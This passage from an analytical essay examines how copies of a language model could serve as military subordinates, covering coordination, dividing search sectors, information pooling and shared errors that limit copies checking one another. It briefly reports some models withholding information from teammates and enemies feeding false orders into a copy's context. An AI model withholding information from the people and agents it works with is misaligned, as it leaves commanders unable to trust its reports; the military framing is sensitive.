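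The newer experiments give little sign that such insight helps copies coordinate. Ballestero and colleagues found almost no average improvement from telling a model that it faced a copy. Yuan and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Hayler and colleagues, in which agents that knew their partner was an identical copy still did not settle on a convention. In Yuan's own test, in which agents tried to predict each other, two copies of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 71 per cent of episodes on average. Pairing Qwen with Gemma 4 26B, from another developer, raised the figure to 84 per cent, above the 78 per cent for two copies of Gemma. Pairing Qwen with a weaker model lowered it to 66 per cent. These figures measure coordination, not the accuracy of self-knowledge, so they don't contradict the 2024 result. But they show that resembling your partner can be a disadvantage even when you try to predict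 it.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) write in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that copies trying to infer what a teammate believes tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

An outsider who can run the model, as the human general does in his exercises, does not need such insight. If he gave 30 new copies Second Company's order and the report of the flood, he would learn what the company is likely to do and how often to expect something other than the ford. A copy in command would probably predict better by running such trials than by relying on asking itself what it would do.

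Running the model works best when only one copy is predicting the other. If Second Company's copy chooses its position without regard to the artillery, the gunners can predict the choice and plan their fire around it. If the company also tries to predict where the gunners will fire, each side's best choice depends on the other's, and the problem of the two fords returns. A commander can avoid this by deciding in advance who adapts to whom. For example, the order could say that Third Company will fit its movements to Second Company's, and that Second Company should act as though Third Company were not there.

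### Ten copies and ten sectors

Suppose a commander wants ten copies, each with a drone, to search ten sectors for an enemy column. He sends them all the same order, to find the column, and then the radio fails. Each copy can search only one sector before the column moves on.

If all ten copies think the northernmost sector is the obvious place to start, they search one sector between them. If each picks one of the ten sectors at random, each copy has a 0.9 chance of missing any given sector, and the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. On average, they cover 10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), or about 6.5 sectors. The chance that they pick ten different sectors is at most 10!/10<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.04 per cent, by the formula that Yuan and colleagues give for copies that choose independently.

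Real copies would probably do worse than perfectly random ones. Suppose they agree 27 per cent of the time, the average that Ballestero and colleagues found when copies had to differ. This would happen if, for example, each copy chose the same favourite sector about 49 per cent of the time and each of the others about 5.7 per cent. Ten copies would then cover about five sectors on average. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the 27 per cent figure comes from questions about cities and flowers, most of which had many more than ten possible answers.

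| How the copies choose | Sectors covered on average | Chance of covering all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All choose the same sector | 1 | 0 |
| About half choose a favourite sector | 5.0 | About 0.001% |
| Each draws a sector at random | 6.5 | 0.04% |
| Each takes the sector with its own number | 10 | 100% |

Numbering the copies from 1 to 10 solves the problem if the order also assigns copy 1 the northernmost sector, copy 2 the next, and so on. The commander could instead send more copies without numbers and have each choose a sector at random, but he would need 22 copies to cover an average of nine sectors, and an average of about 29 copies to cover all ten.

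The copies could try to number themselves, but this is difficult. Zhang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, notes that a random number shared by all agents does not distinguish them. If each agent draws its own number, two may draw the same one, and they have to communicate to find out. Even if all ten numbers are different, a copy that has drawn 583,211 doesn't know whether it is third or eighth in line. It is simpler for the commander to assign the numbers before the radio fails. Units already have distinct names, so an order can send Second Company to the upper ford and Third Company to the lower.

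Randomness can still be useful once the copies have a rank order. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained teams of agents by trial and error, including on simulated combat from the video game StarCraft. In combat scenarios outside their training, the agents scored 49.7 per cent with a random rank order and zero with unstructured noise. These agents were not language models, but the result fits Yuan's finding that a higher temperature cannot replace a label.

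The researchers add that an enemy finds it harder to predict an ordering the agents draw for themselves than one based on visible cues. A commander with numbered copies could get a similar benefit by giving them all the same secret seed. Each copy would use the seed to shuffle the list of sectors in the same way, then take the sector at its own number. The copies would still cover all ten sectors, but an enemy without the seed could not tell which copy would be where. An enemy who captured one copy with the seed and the list in its context would know all ten positions.

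Numbers work only if every copy counts the sectors in the same way. Yuan and colleagues showed their two copies the same targets in different orders and told them that the orders might differ. Before this change, pairs that chose the most useful action had succeeded 97 per cent of the time at taking targets together, but now they almost always failed. Pairs that worked out a division of labour still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, mostly by sorting the targets by name. A commander's order should therefore state how to count the sectors, for instance from north to south.

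When a commander has not foreseen what will need dividing, copies can sometimes divide it by position instead of by number. Aharon and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players each decide who should get each disk on a board, and both are penalized if their decisions conflict. GPT-oss-120B, playing against recorded human choices, did about as well as a program that gave every disk to the nearest player. Ten scattered copies could use the same rule to divide a search, with each copy taking the sector it is nearest to. This works only if every sector has a single nearest copy and the copies know where the others are, which they may not without a radio.

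If each copy searches the sector matching its number and the enemy destroys copy 4, sector 4 goes unsearched, because the other nine have no reason to look there. They still cover nine sectors, compared with about 6.1 on average if each chose at random. The commander can add a standing rule that every copy moves to the next sector after an hour, with copy 10 going to sector 1. Copy 3 then searches sector 4 even if it doesn't know that copy 4 is gone, and copies that keep to the timetable don't meet. But the search takes longer, and the column may have left sector 4 before copy 3 arrives.

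## Copies that hold different information

In that search, copy 3 keeps to the timetable because it can't learn that copy 4 is gone. If it knew, it might go straight to sector 4. Most experiments so far gave copies the same order and the same report, but copies in the field would have the same information only for the first few minutes. After that, a commander has to predict what subordinates will do when they have read things he hasn't.

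### How contexts come apart

Much of the difference comes from being in different places, as when Second Company's copy sees that the bridge is gone and Third Company's copy doesn't. But copies' contexts can also diverge when they start with the same information. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) estimates that recent models can consider roughly 200,000 to a million tokens at once, or between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages. A busy day of drone reports and radio traffic could fill that. The software then drops or summarizes older material, and because copies write their summaries by sampling, two copies with the same text at noon may have different summaries of it at one o'clock.

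A summary that suits one reader may not suit another. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025), published by the U.S. Army War College, describes a hypothetical AI system that replaces 40 reports of collapsed bridges with a single message. The system tells a battalion commander that the main supply route is compromised and recommends another within four hours. That is enough for a commander choosing a road, but an engineer company that received only this message couldn't tell which bridges to repair.

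Memory files make differences between copies last longer. If Second Company's copy noted last week that the ford becomes impassable after two days of rain, and Third Company's copy was elsewhere, the two will draw different conclusions from the same weather report. Clearing their contexts doesn't remove the difference if the software reloads the notes afterwards.

The enemy can also add false information to a copy's context, by sending a false order in headquarters' name or setting out dummy tanks for a drone to find. The deceived copy may reason soundly from what it believes, so the commander would see no error in its reasoning. Its neighbours may then pass the falsehood on. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which forecasting agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking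 whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Training each copy further on its own experience would make their weights differ too. An operator who wants to keep the copies identical can store the lessons in files and give every copy the same files. The operator can also train one model on the lessons from all the copies and send the new weights to the whole force, but that requires a link that can carry a very large file.

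Human units drift apart in the same way. Lythgoe's *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) explains that a commander and his subordinates agree on a picture of the coming battle, and the battle then departs from it. Unless they update the picture, their unspoken coordination weakens and eventually stops. Copies may start with closer agreement than officers do, but having identical weights does not slow this loss, because events cause it.

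### Predicting the rule and predicting the act

Differences in information between copies don't undermine the argument for using them as subordinates, provided that information is the only thing that differs. Armies delegate because subordinates know things that their commander doesn't. Matei and Reed call uneven information a pillar of mission command, with detailed data flowing up the chain and short statements of intent flowing down. If the copies knew exactly what the commander knew, he could decide everything himself.

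A subordinate's actions depend on the information it has and how it responds to that information. A copy's weights and standing instructions determine how it responds, apart from sampling, so a commander can learn this from trials. He may then know exactly what a company led by a copy would do if a bridge were destroyed, but not what the company is doing now, because nobody has told him whether the bridge is still standing. With human officers, he is also less sure how they would respond. In Shattuck's study, some company commanders went wrong because they never consulted their commander's intent.

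An example with invented figures shows how much each kind of knowledge is worth. Suppose the commander knows the decisive local fact in a share *k* of cases. He correctly predicts the subordinate's act in a share *r* of those cases and a share *g* of the rest.

match rate = *k* × *r* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

If a commander knows the decisive fact 60 per cent of the time, and predicts a copy's decision correctly 95 per cent of the time when he knows it and 30 per cent when he doesn't, he will be right 69 per cent of the time overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69). Perfect knowledge of the copy's decision rule would raise this only to 72 per cent, while learning the decisive fact in 80 per cent of cases would raise it to 82 per cent.

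We can compare the copies with human officers whom the commander predicts correctly 70 per cent of the time when he knows the fact and 30 per cent of the time when he doesn't.

| Commander knows the decisive fact (%) | Match rate, copies (%) | Match rate, officers (%) | Advantage of copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 70 | 25 |
| 80 | 82 | 62 | 20 |
| 60 | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| 20 | 43 | 38 | 5 |

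The advantage of copies is *k* times the difference in *r*, so it shrinks as the commander learns less about local events. He will usually learn least when the links are down, which is when he most needs mission command. The 95 per cent figure may also be too high, because it assumes that the decision depends on one fact. A copy's context also holds other material from the whole morning, and in the coordination experiments changing the order of a list was enough to change one model's choice.

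However, a commander who knows the rule can run the model on each situation that seems possible and record the results. Suppose Second Company goes to the mill if the bridge stands, to the ford if it doesn't, and to the cutting if the ford is also too deep. He can keep his artillery off all three places until he hears more. He can also rewrite the order so that the missing fact matters less, for example by naming the cutting as the place to go whenever the bridge is unusable.

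He can also infer facts from a subordinate's actions. Suppose he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the bridge is gone, and that a copy would be at the ford 95 per cent of the time if it were gone and 5 per cent of the time if it weren't. A drone then sees Second Company at the ford. The chance that the bridge is gone is now 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04), or about 83 per cent. If a human officer would be at the ford 70 per cent of the time with the bridge gone and 20 per cent of the time with it standing, the same sighting would raise the chance only to about 47 per cent. These figures are invented too, but they show that others can infer more about a subordinate's situation from its movements when its behaviour is predictable.

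### How well copies pool what they know

When the radio works for a few minutes, copies can reduce the differences in what they know by talking, but they often do it badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven popular frameworks for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and classified the failures. The classification covers 14 kinds of failure found in 1,642 annotated runs, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a test based on it. Most of the failures came from how people had specified and coordinated the work rather than from weak models. In one group of failures, agents don't keep track of what the others know, do or intend.

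Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used the hidden profile, a test that psychologists designed for human groups, to separate missing information from other causes. All members of a group receive the same facts, which favour a wrong answer. Each member also has facts of its own, and the group can find the right answer only by combining these.

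In one task, four agents choose between three places of safety. All four know that West City has hotels ready across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, another that a dam upstream is about to release water, a third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire has blocked the truck. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is the right answer, but no agent can work this out from its own facts.

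Li and colleagues ran 65 such tasks with 15 models, in groups whose agents all ran on the same model. After discussion the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 points below its score with all the facts. To look for the cause, the researchers then varied the conditions for groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks.

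| Condition | Correct after discussion (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3 |
| Agents told that their information may differ | 36.7 |
| Agents told to share everything | 46.7 |
| One agent told to dissent | 49.2 |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 10.0 |
| Every agent discloses all its facts before discussion | 96.7 |

The agents could use the facts once they had them, but they mostly failed to bring up the ones they held. Telling them to share everything solved only part of the problem. An operator should therefore have the software send each copy's observations automatically instead of letting the copies decide what to mention.

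Human groups are also bad at pooling information. On the three tasks, they were right 38.5 per cent of the time after discussion and 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts. They did worse than GPT-4.1 with all the facts, but better when they had to find the answer through discussion. A meta-analysis of similar human studies, cited in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups spend much more of their discussion on what everyone knows than on what only one member knows.

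Larger groups did worse. The success rate was 51.4 per cent with three GPT-4.1 agents and 2.3 per cent with seven, though the tasks differed between group sizes. In *SILO-BENCH*, which spreads the data for computing problems among agents, teams of more than 50 agents never solved the hardest problems. The models in the hidden-profile study date from 2025, and its agents didn't know that their facts differed unless the researchers told them. Copies posted to different places would know this from their orders, but in the table knowing it helped only a little.

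Some models also withhold information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in a game where they lost nothing by helping and were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Every subordinate copied from such a model would be a poor reporter, so a commander should test for this before relying on their reports.

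### What a short message should contain

Suppose one copy knows which of two calibres its guns take, another knows which of the two its lorries carry, and they have a few seconds of radio time. If each sends its estimate of whether the shells will fit, both will truthfully say 50 per cent, whatever they have seen. If each sends the calibre, the question is settled. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, analyse a problem of this form and measure what the estimates lose:

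loss = H(answer | estimates) − H(answer | evidence)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. For the shells, one bit remains with the estimates and none with the evidence, so the estimates lose all the information about the answer. In a test where one agent knew a customer's requirements and another knew the product's specifications, combining their estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications gave it in all 60. Running the same model didn't help the agents in each team recover facts that nobody had sent.

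Sharing estimates is enough when each copy has independent evidence about the same fact. If three independent sensors are each 70 per cent reliable, and all three indicate that a tank is in the wood, the odds rise from even to (0.7/0.3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. But if the three copies have looked at the same photograph, this calculation counts it three times. Chu and Shen's method for combining estimates corrects for shared evidence, but it requires knowing what evidence the copies have in common.

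Asking a question first can also save radio time. In one test, one agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries and another needed a single entry. With only 64 tokens to send, the pair was right in 74 of 100 cases when the first agent sent as much of the table as it could, and in all 100 when the second agent first said which entry it needed. A compact code that fitted the whole table into the message worked equally well. Gemma, a smaller model, gained nothing from asking first because it left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

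An agent can receive a complete message and still make a mistake when using it. When one agent received a compact table of 1,024 entries in full from another, it looked up the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it was right in all 25, so a copy that must answer quickly may make poor use of what it receives.

False reports are harder to repair. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided patient records and disaster reports among agents, gave one agent misleading evidence and put false facts into their shared information. Averaged over 21 combinations of model and setting, teams answered the question correctly 64.7 per cent of the time, but they identified the unreliable agent only 14.3 per cent of the time and scored 43.1 per cent for reconstructing the true record. They often got the answer right because the question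 didn't depend on the false facts. Of the broader treatment plans based on records that still contained errors, 43 per cent were inconsistent with plans based on the true record.

Even when all the information was true, spreading it out lowered the reconstruction score by about 34 per cent compared with a system that had the complete record, but lowered the accuracy of the answers by only 7 to 12 per cent. Two companies can therefore both act correctly at the ford today while disagreeing about a road that will matter tomorrow. A high match rate in the first hours doesn't show that the copies still have a common picture.

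Wan and colleagues got better results by having the agents settle their conflicts first, then check each shared fact against the agents they trusted, and only then answer. Compared with ordinary collaboration, the reconstruction score rose by 83 per cent and accuracy on the question by 18 per cent. In the main tests exactly one agent was misleading, and the procedure relied on this. A headquarters would not know how many of its copies an enemy had deceived.

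### Deciding at headquarters instead

If copies are poor at pooling facts, an operator could have each one send everything it sees to a single copy at headquarters, which then decides for all of them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a central planner could not run an economy this way, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot and much of it can't be passed on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that AI weakens this argument by turning more local knowledge into data that can be sent and by increasing how much one decision-maker can process. They see early signs of this in business. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples.

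Their model has a headquarters and *N* local managers. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ when headquarters directs the units together. A manager can produce a share α of that effort's uncoordinated value without headquarters, and headquarters can keep track of at most *K* units. Central control is certain to be better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For ten companies that can each produce half their value alone, central control is better than delegation if λ is above 1.61 and headquarters can follow all ten. If headquarters can follow only four, the threshold rises to 4.03. More processing power thus makes central control easier to justify. A λ below the threshold doesn't prove that delegation is better, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

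In the model, the main reason for local control is incentives. A café manager who owns her shop works harder to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with the franchise. A copy has no income to protect, so this reason for delegating mostly doesn't apply. The copy on the spot also has the same tactical skill as the copy at headquarters, whereas human officers may differ.

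Other evidence also favours centralising when communication links work. Single agents with all the facts did far better than groups in the hidden-profile tests, and *ToMAS* reports that a simple system generally beats a team of agents at equal cost. An operator with a good link and a manageable amount of material should probably gather the facts in one place.

Lythgoe writes that armies' efforts to give higher commanders a better view of the battle have been largely fruitless and sometimes harmful, because lower units had to keep sending headquarters information. AI may ease that burden by writing and reading the reports. But Matei and Reed warn that a clearer view could tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. They want AI to sort the incoming data and send each unit only what it needs. Their evidence for the benefit is limited, and includes a student simulation at the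 U.S. Military Academy in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11 minutes to 7.7.

### When delegation to copies still wins

Headquarters can't decide for a company it can't reach. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a copy at headquarters with everyone's reports makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time, and a copy on the spot does so 75 per cent of the time. If a company does nothing useful until an answer arrives, central control is better than local judgement only if the answer arrives in time in more than 83 per cent of cases (0.75/0.90). A sensible operator would instead tell the company to ask, wait for a fixed time, and then act on its own judgement. That is at least as good as never asking, as long as the delay does no harm. But the company's neighbours then have to predict whether the answer got through, as well as what the company would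 do without it.

Waiting for headquarters usually does some harm. If an enemy column is ten minutes from the ford and headquarters takes eight minutes to collect the reports, read them and reply, Second Company has two minutes left to cover three kilometres. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that delay and failing links can favour local decisions even in an economy run wholly by AI. Their example is combat drones, which may have to respond within milliseconds. They add that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so agents on the spot may still need the authority to act when something unforeseen happens.

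Headquarters may also have too much to read. If ten companies each produced 150,000 tokens of reports in a day, it would receive 1.5 million, more than the upper figure Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give for the context size of recent models. It could divide the reading among several copies, but those copies would then hold different information and have to share it, which is the problem headquarters was supposed to solve. Larger contexts will raise the limit, though sensors will probably produce more as well. A company's copy needs only its own reports in full and a short summary of everyone else's, so decisions that depend mostly on local facts are the best to leave to it.

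A force can move between the two methods during one operation, as the Israeli army did in 1967. Its 1956 campaign had been loosely controlled, but Lythgoe describes how division commanders in 1967 made sure that brigades supported one another. Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the coast towards El Arish, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Lythgoe recommends a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates the force, passes on the plan, lets subordinates use their initiative and then collects their reports. With copies, one turn of the cycle could happen each time the radio link opened. The software would send every copy's observations to headquarters, which would send the same checked picture back to all of them.

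Lythgoe illustrates why the reports matter with the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Friedrich Kirchner, commanding the 1st Panzer Division, pressed on during the night without orders. His corps commander, Heinz Guderian, wanted armoured units to act this way, but it left Kirchner's infantry in a narrow strip of ground without tanks. Guderian had crossed the river himself and was with the division when scouts reported French tanks gathering for a counterattack. He hurried back to the crossing and had his staff send tanks over, and the tanks reached the key ridge near Bulson just before the French.

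## Errors that all copies share

At Sedan, Kirchner left his infantry without tanks, and Guderian saw the danger in time to send some. A force is safer when one commander can catch what another has missed. Copies of a model may be poor at catching each other's mistakes, because the cause of one copy's mistake is probably in the weights they all share.

Two copies watching a river for enemy columns might each miss 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, both miss the same column 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they share every error, both miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the second copy does not improve detection.

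Suppose that the two copies each lead a company in an ambush, which works only if both choose the right position. Each chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the ambush fails 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup>). If their errors are fully shared, it fails only 20 per cent of the time. Shared errors therefore make failure more likely when one copy is supposed to cover for another's mistake, and less likely when a single mistake is enough to cause failure.

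The same calculation for three copies includes the case in which they vote.

| The group fails if | Independent errors (%) | Fully shared errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.8 | 20 |
| At least two are wrong | 10.4 | 20 |
| At least one is wrong | 48.8 | 20 |

A commander who tested each copy separately would find it right 80 per cent of the time in each of these cases. To learn how a group will fail, he has to give several copies the same problems and count how often they are wrong together.

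### Two ways to count independent checkers

Where a group fails only if every member fails, Beaumaster and Schrater calculate its effective number of checkers:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = ln P(all wrong) / ln P(one wrong)

Suppose two watchers each miss 20 per cent of columns. If their errors are independent, 4 per cent of columns get past both, and the pair counts as ln 0.04 / ln 0.2 = 2 independent watchers. If they share every error, the pair counts as 1. If 12 per cent of columns get past both, the pair counts as 1.3.

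Averaged estimates need a different formula. If *n* copies each estimate when the column will reach the ford, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand copies are worth no more than two independent estimates.

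The two formulas can give different answers for the same group. Suppose that one drone picture in ten fools every copy, and that on the other nine each copy errs independently one time in nine. Each copy is then wrong 20 per cent of the time. Ten copies are all wrong on the picture that fools everyone and almost never on the others, so they fail together 10 per cent of the time. That makes them equivalent to ln 0.1 / ln 0.2 = 1.4 independent checkers. The correlation between two copies' errors is 0.44, so the averaging formula gives 2.0. Two independent checkers would both be wrong on only 4 per cent of pictures, so a commander who used the averaging formula would expect fewer than half the joint failures that actually occur.

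### Three observers in a game of Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help one another with brief hints. In Beaumaster and Schrater's version, each of four players secretly followed one of two conventions. Under one, a hint about colour meant "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards". The other reversed these meanings. A hint in the wrong convention could make a teammate play the wrong card, so each player's three teammates tried to work out which convention that player followed.

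Five language models read the record of the first two rounds of each of 250 games and named every player's convention. Each model did this four times per game at temperature 1. In a team of copies, each observer was assigned a different one of these four answers, so the copies had the same context and differed only through sampling. The table covers only players who had received at least one hint, because the record contained no evidence about the others.

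| Observers | One observer wrong (%) | All three wrong (%) | All three wrong if independent (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4 mini | 32.4 | 15.8 | 3.4 | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0 | 12.6 | 1.8 | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5 | 11.7 | 0.7 | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 | 1.11 |
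| Mixed: Claude models only | 17.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| Mixed: three Claude models and GPT | 20.4 | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.63 |

From the weakest model to the strongest, a single observer's error rate fell by almost two thirds, but the rate at which three copies failed together fell by less than half. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. When one copy of Opus misread a player, the other three did too 78 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. Four copies of Opus therefore failed together about 9 per cent of the time, the same as three.

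As a model improves, it seems to first lose the mistakes that vary from sample to sample. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones that every copy makes. A commander who buys better copies therefore gets subordinates that are individually more reliable but probably catch a smaller share of one another's mistakes.

Some joint failures came from the cases rather than the model, because a misleading record misleads any reader. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated this part with a statistical model that accounted only for how hard each player was to read and how accurate each language model was. For the different language models, it predicted joint failures at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if failures were independent. Copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as the statistical model predicted. Copies of Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini did not fail together more often than predicted.

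Mixing models removed the extra joint failures seen among identical copies, but the mixed teams still failed together on hard cases. The all-Claude mixed team was less accurate on average than the copies of Opus, yet its joint failure rate was lower, at 7.5 per cent against 9.0. Replacing one Claude model with GPT-5.4 mini lowered average accuracy further and left the joint failure rate at 7.5 per cent. These differences are small, and most of the mixed teams' joint failures would not have happened if their errors had been independent.

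More reasoning did not help. When the researchers ran Opus 5.5 on 125 of the games at its maximum reasoning effort, it used 13 times as many tokens per answer but was right about hinted players 86.9 per cent of the time, the same as at normal effort. Three copies were worth 1.10 observers. The extra reasoning did make the copies rely less on a default when they had no evidence. They named convention A, the one listed first, for 89 per cent of unhinted players at normal effort and 69 per cent at maximum effort. Such a default is another shared error. If ten copies without reports all assume that the road north is open, none of them will send a scout to check.

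To test whether the prompt had caused the shared errors, the researchers swapped the definitions of the two conventions while keeping the labels, and asked the models again. Three copies were then worth between 1.08 and 1.51 observers. In another test, half of each team's copies received the swapped labels, which broke the shared default. These teams still did worse than teams with independent errors in all 12 comparisons, but only three differences were statistically significant.

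### What shared errors did to the game

Beaumaster and Schrater also simulated how teams would score if they acted on their beliefs. On their scale, 0 is the score of a cautious team, which gives only hints that are safe in either convention, and 1 is the score of a team that knows every convention. A team loses lives by playing wrong cards, and the game ends with no points if it runs out of lives.

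| Accuracy of beliefs (%) | Independent errors | Errors shared by all observers |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | +0.09 | −0.24 |
| 70 | +0.26 | −0.09 |

In teams with five lives, acting on beliefs was better than caution once the beliefs were about 62 per cent accurate if errors were independent, and about 73 per cent accurate if errors were shared. With shared errors, letting copies act on guesses that were 70 per cent accurate would therefore have made the team do worse than never guessing. Shared errors were more harmful because when everyone misread a player, nobody could save that player's most important cards, and the team lost 28 to 36 per cent more of them.

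The researchers predicted that shared errors would instead help in games with a single life, because one bad misreading can end the game. They measured a gain of 0.009, which they could not distinguish from zero. Shared errors made fatal mistakes rarer but still led to the loss of important cards, and the two effects cancelled out. Most military operations probably combine both in the same way, because companies need one another's cover against surprises and a plan may also depend on all of them doing their part.

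How much harm an error does can matter more than how common it is. In a second test, a coordinator assigned twelve workers to tasks based on its beliefs about the rules they followed. As coordinator, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified only about half of these rules correctly, well below the accuracy at which independent errors would stop doing harm. Its assignments still produced better results than leaving the workers alone, because only 1 per cent of its errors were of the more harmful kind.

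The experiments are recent, and nobody seems to have repeated them. They used controlled games and essentially one prompt. Of the 73 predictions the researchers fixed in advance and published, 48 held, 3 held in part, 21 failed and 1 went unscored. The predictions about copies failing together were among those that held.

### People who share a course or a team

People share errors too. Beaumaster and Schrater measured how much in three existing datasets of human judgements: labels for images, judgements of the emotion an actor is showing, and forecasts of world events. Three people who judged the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as independent judges of the same accuracy would be. The ratio was 2.7 for emotions and forecasts.

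The forecasts come from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament with 6,608 forecasters and 497 resolved questions. Three forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions. Three copies of Opus 5.5 reading a hinted player were all wrong 9.0 per cent of the time. In both cases, the rate would be 0.15 per cent if errors were independent. The tasks are so different that the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that excellent people are less likely than copies to all be wrong together, though still much more likely than if their errors were independent.

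The tournament results also fit the idea that people's shared errors come more from shared information than from a shared method. The organizers assigned training at random, and forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than forecasters with different training. Teammates saw one another's forecasts, and pairs of teammates were both wrong 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Trios of teammates were all wrong 1.21 times as often as trios from different teams. However, teams may not have been assigned at random, so similar people may have ended up together.

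This is somewhat reassuring for an army that trains all its officers at one academy, but less so for one that uses AI copies, because copies have far more in common than officers who took the same course.

### Thirty estimates that count as one

A headquarters often wants an estimate, such as how many lorries a road can carry in an hour or when a column will arrive. It could ask thirty copies and average their answers.

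Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for estimates of quantities such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Fifteen open models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions, and they measured the errors in powers of ten. Like Hägele and colleagues, they separated each model's average error on a question, which all its copies share, from the scatter of individual answers around that average.

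For the typical model, the shared part accounted for 0.906 of the variance in errors. This figure is also the correlation ρ between two copies' errors across the set of questions, so thirty answers count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent ones. If a copy's estimate of an arrival time is typically off by 30 minutes, the average of thirty copies' estimates would be off by about 28.6 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for thirty independent estimates.

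The measured improvement was just as small. Teams of thirty had 1.7 per cent less error than a single copy in the typical model and 5.4 per cent less in the best case. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent if the copies' errors on each question had centred on zero.

On any given question, copies of a model drew their answers independently from the same distribution, so one copy's deviation from the model's average did not help predict another's. But the distribution was centred on the wrong value, so the copies shared an error. All fifteen models, for instance, tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, although this tendency explained only about 17 per cent of the shared error.

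Discussion made the copies agree more but barely improved their accuracy. After three rounds in which copies in teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of their answers had shrunk by 93 per cent, but their shared error was as large as before. The team's error was 2.1 per cent lower than a single copy's, but the team used fifteen times as much computing, and copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much. A headquarters that sees five copies converge on one figure therefore learns very little about whether the figure is correct.

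Other ways of making the copies differ did little better. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1 made the answers about four times as scattered but changed the teams' error by at most about 1 per cent. Answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty such answers would be equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. A team of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than the same models in separate teams of copies, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

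These were small models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and the researchers had switched off long reasoning. Stronger models may have smaller shared errors. But the benefit of averaging depends more on the proportion of the error that all copies share, and in Hanabi that proportion grew with the strength of the model. Averaging works when the copies' answers scatter widely around a good answer. On a short set of questions about the number of objects in a container, teams of gpt-oss-20b reduced the model's error by 21.7 per cent.

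### Many reports from one source

Copies can also share an error because they have read the same faulty report. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, separated this kind of error from errors in the model. In the experiment, a small model of Anthropic's Haiku class read invented memos about companies and worked out each company's revenue from three figures. Each memo was slightly wrong about the revenue.

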